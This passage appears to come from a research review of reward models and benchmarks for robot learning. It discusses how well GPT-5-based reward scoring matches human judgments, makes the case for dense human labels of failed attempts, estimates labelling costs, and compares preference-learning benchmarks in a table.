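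Adding up rewards may skew these figures, because it favours slow attempts if the videos differ in length. A reward that rises evenly from 0 to 1 adds up to about 5 over 10 frames and about 10 over 20, although both robots finished the job. The test also takes each evaluator's scores as correct, so their margin of error is unknown. If a second evaluator would have agreed on only 80% of pairs, no model could be expected to reach 100%. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may judge better.

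Tian, Wu and Bajcsy then gave GVL examples of failure before it scored an attempt. Written descriptions hardly helped. Adding videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a frame-by-frame reward for a failed attempt raised it by about 10% on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks that the model was tested on, so the benefit could be smaller for a new task.

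### The case for dense human labels, and the cost

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy conclude that the field needs recordings of failed and unsafe behaviour, and benchmarks in which skilled human evaluators label real robot data moment by moment instead of once per attempt. They argue that existing benchmarks often take their labels from simple rules or from other vision-language models, so a reward model can look accurate while failing in the cases people care about.

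They answer the objection that cameras can't capture force or touch by noting that people watching the same videos did notice the failures. They also argue that a model can't simply report its own uncertainty instead of learning from bad examples, because nobody can calibrate false approvals using successes alone. In response to the proposal to replace learned rewards with formal rules, they accept that rules are easier to inspect and may complement learned rewards, but point out that rules have been hard to extend to the variety of the real world.

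Their own experiment supports the demand for real failures better than the one for dense human labels. The model generated ten sets of frame-by-frame rewards for each pair of attempts, and the researchers gave GVL one that ranked the two attempts as the human evaluator had. One human preference per pair was therefore enough to produce a useful dense label, which is an argument for trying this method before collecting dense labels from people. The argument does not extend to benchmarks, because labels written by a model would be a poor standard for testing models of the same kind.

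Running the robots probably costs more than labeling the videos. If a laboratory records 1,000 attempts of 30 seconds each and takes two minutes to reset the scene after each one, it needs about 42 hours of robot time, usually with someone present. A viewer who typed one score for every second of video, at three seconds per score, would need 25 hours. A viewer who rated the video with a mouse while it played, as GUIDE's participants did, would need just over 8 hours, so three viewers could each label every attempt independently in about 25 hours of combined work.

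Laboratories that already have recordings of failures can add human labels at moderate cost, while deliberately producing new failures is slow and can damage equipment. Dense ratings also have weaknesses, since people react late and have no fixed scale for rating a single second. Asking viewers to mark when an attempt went wrong would be quicker and would still show whether a reward model detects the failure. Several viewers should label at least some of the same videos, so that the benchmark records how much people agree.

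Even a densely labelled benchmark would test a reward model only on behaviour already in its dataset. Tien and colleagues' reward models did well on new comparisons, but robots trained with them often failed. A benchmark for reward models should therefore also include training some policies with them and having people judge the results.

The table compares these benchmarks and methods.

| Benchmark or method | What people provide | What software computes | How it measures success |
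|---|---|---|---|
| B-Pref | Nothing | Comparisons with built-in errors | Task reward or success rate |
| Uni-RLHF, Yuan and colleagues | Comparisons from about 100 crowd workers, and some attribute and keypoint labels | A second set of labels from the task reward | Task reward for robots, game score for Atari, success rate for driving |
| Preference Transformer and DPPO label sets | 100 to 500 expert comparisons per dataset | Scripted labels for some tasks | Usually task reward |
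| Multi-type library, Metz and colleagues | Nothing | Six kinds of feedback from the task reward and expert policies | Task reward |
| LIBERO-PeRM, Li, Tang and colleagues | Skill demonstrations, reviews and plausibility ratings | Further demonstrations and satisfaction labels | Success rate, and preference satisfaction by rules and image checks |
| GUIDE, Zhang and colleagues | Ten minutes of live ratings per game | Ratings for the next ten minutes | Game score or success rate |
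| RL-SaLLM-F, Tu and colleagues | A written task description | A language model's comparisons and imaginary clips | Success rate |
| RoboArena test, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy | Scores for real robot attempts | Frame-by-frame rewards from three models | Share of pairs ranked as the evaluator ranked them |
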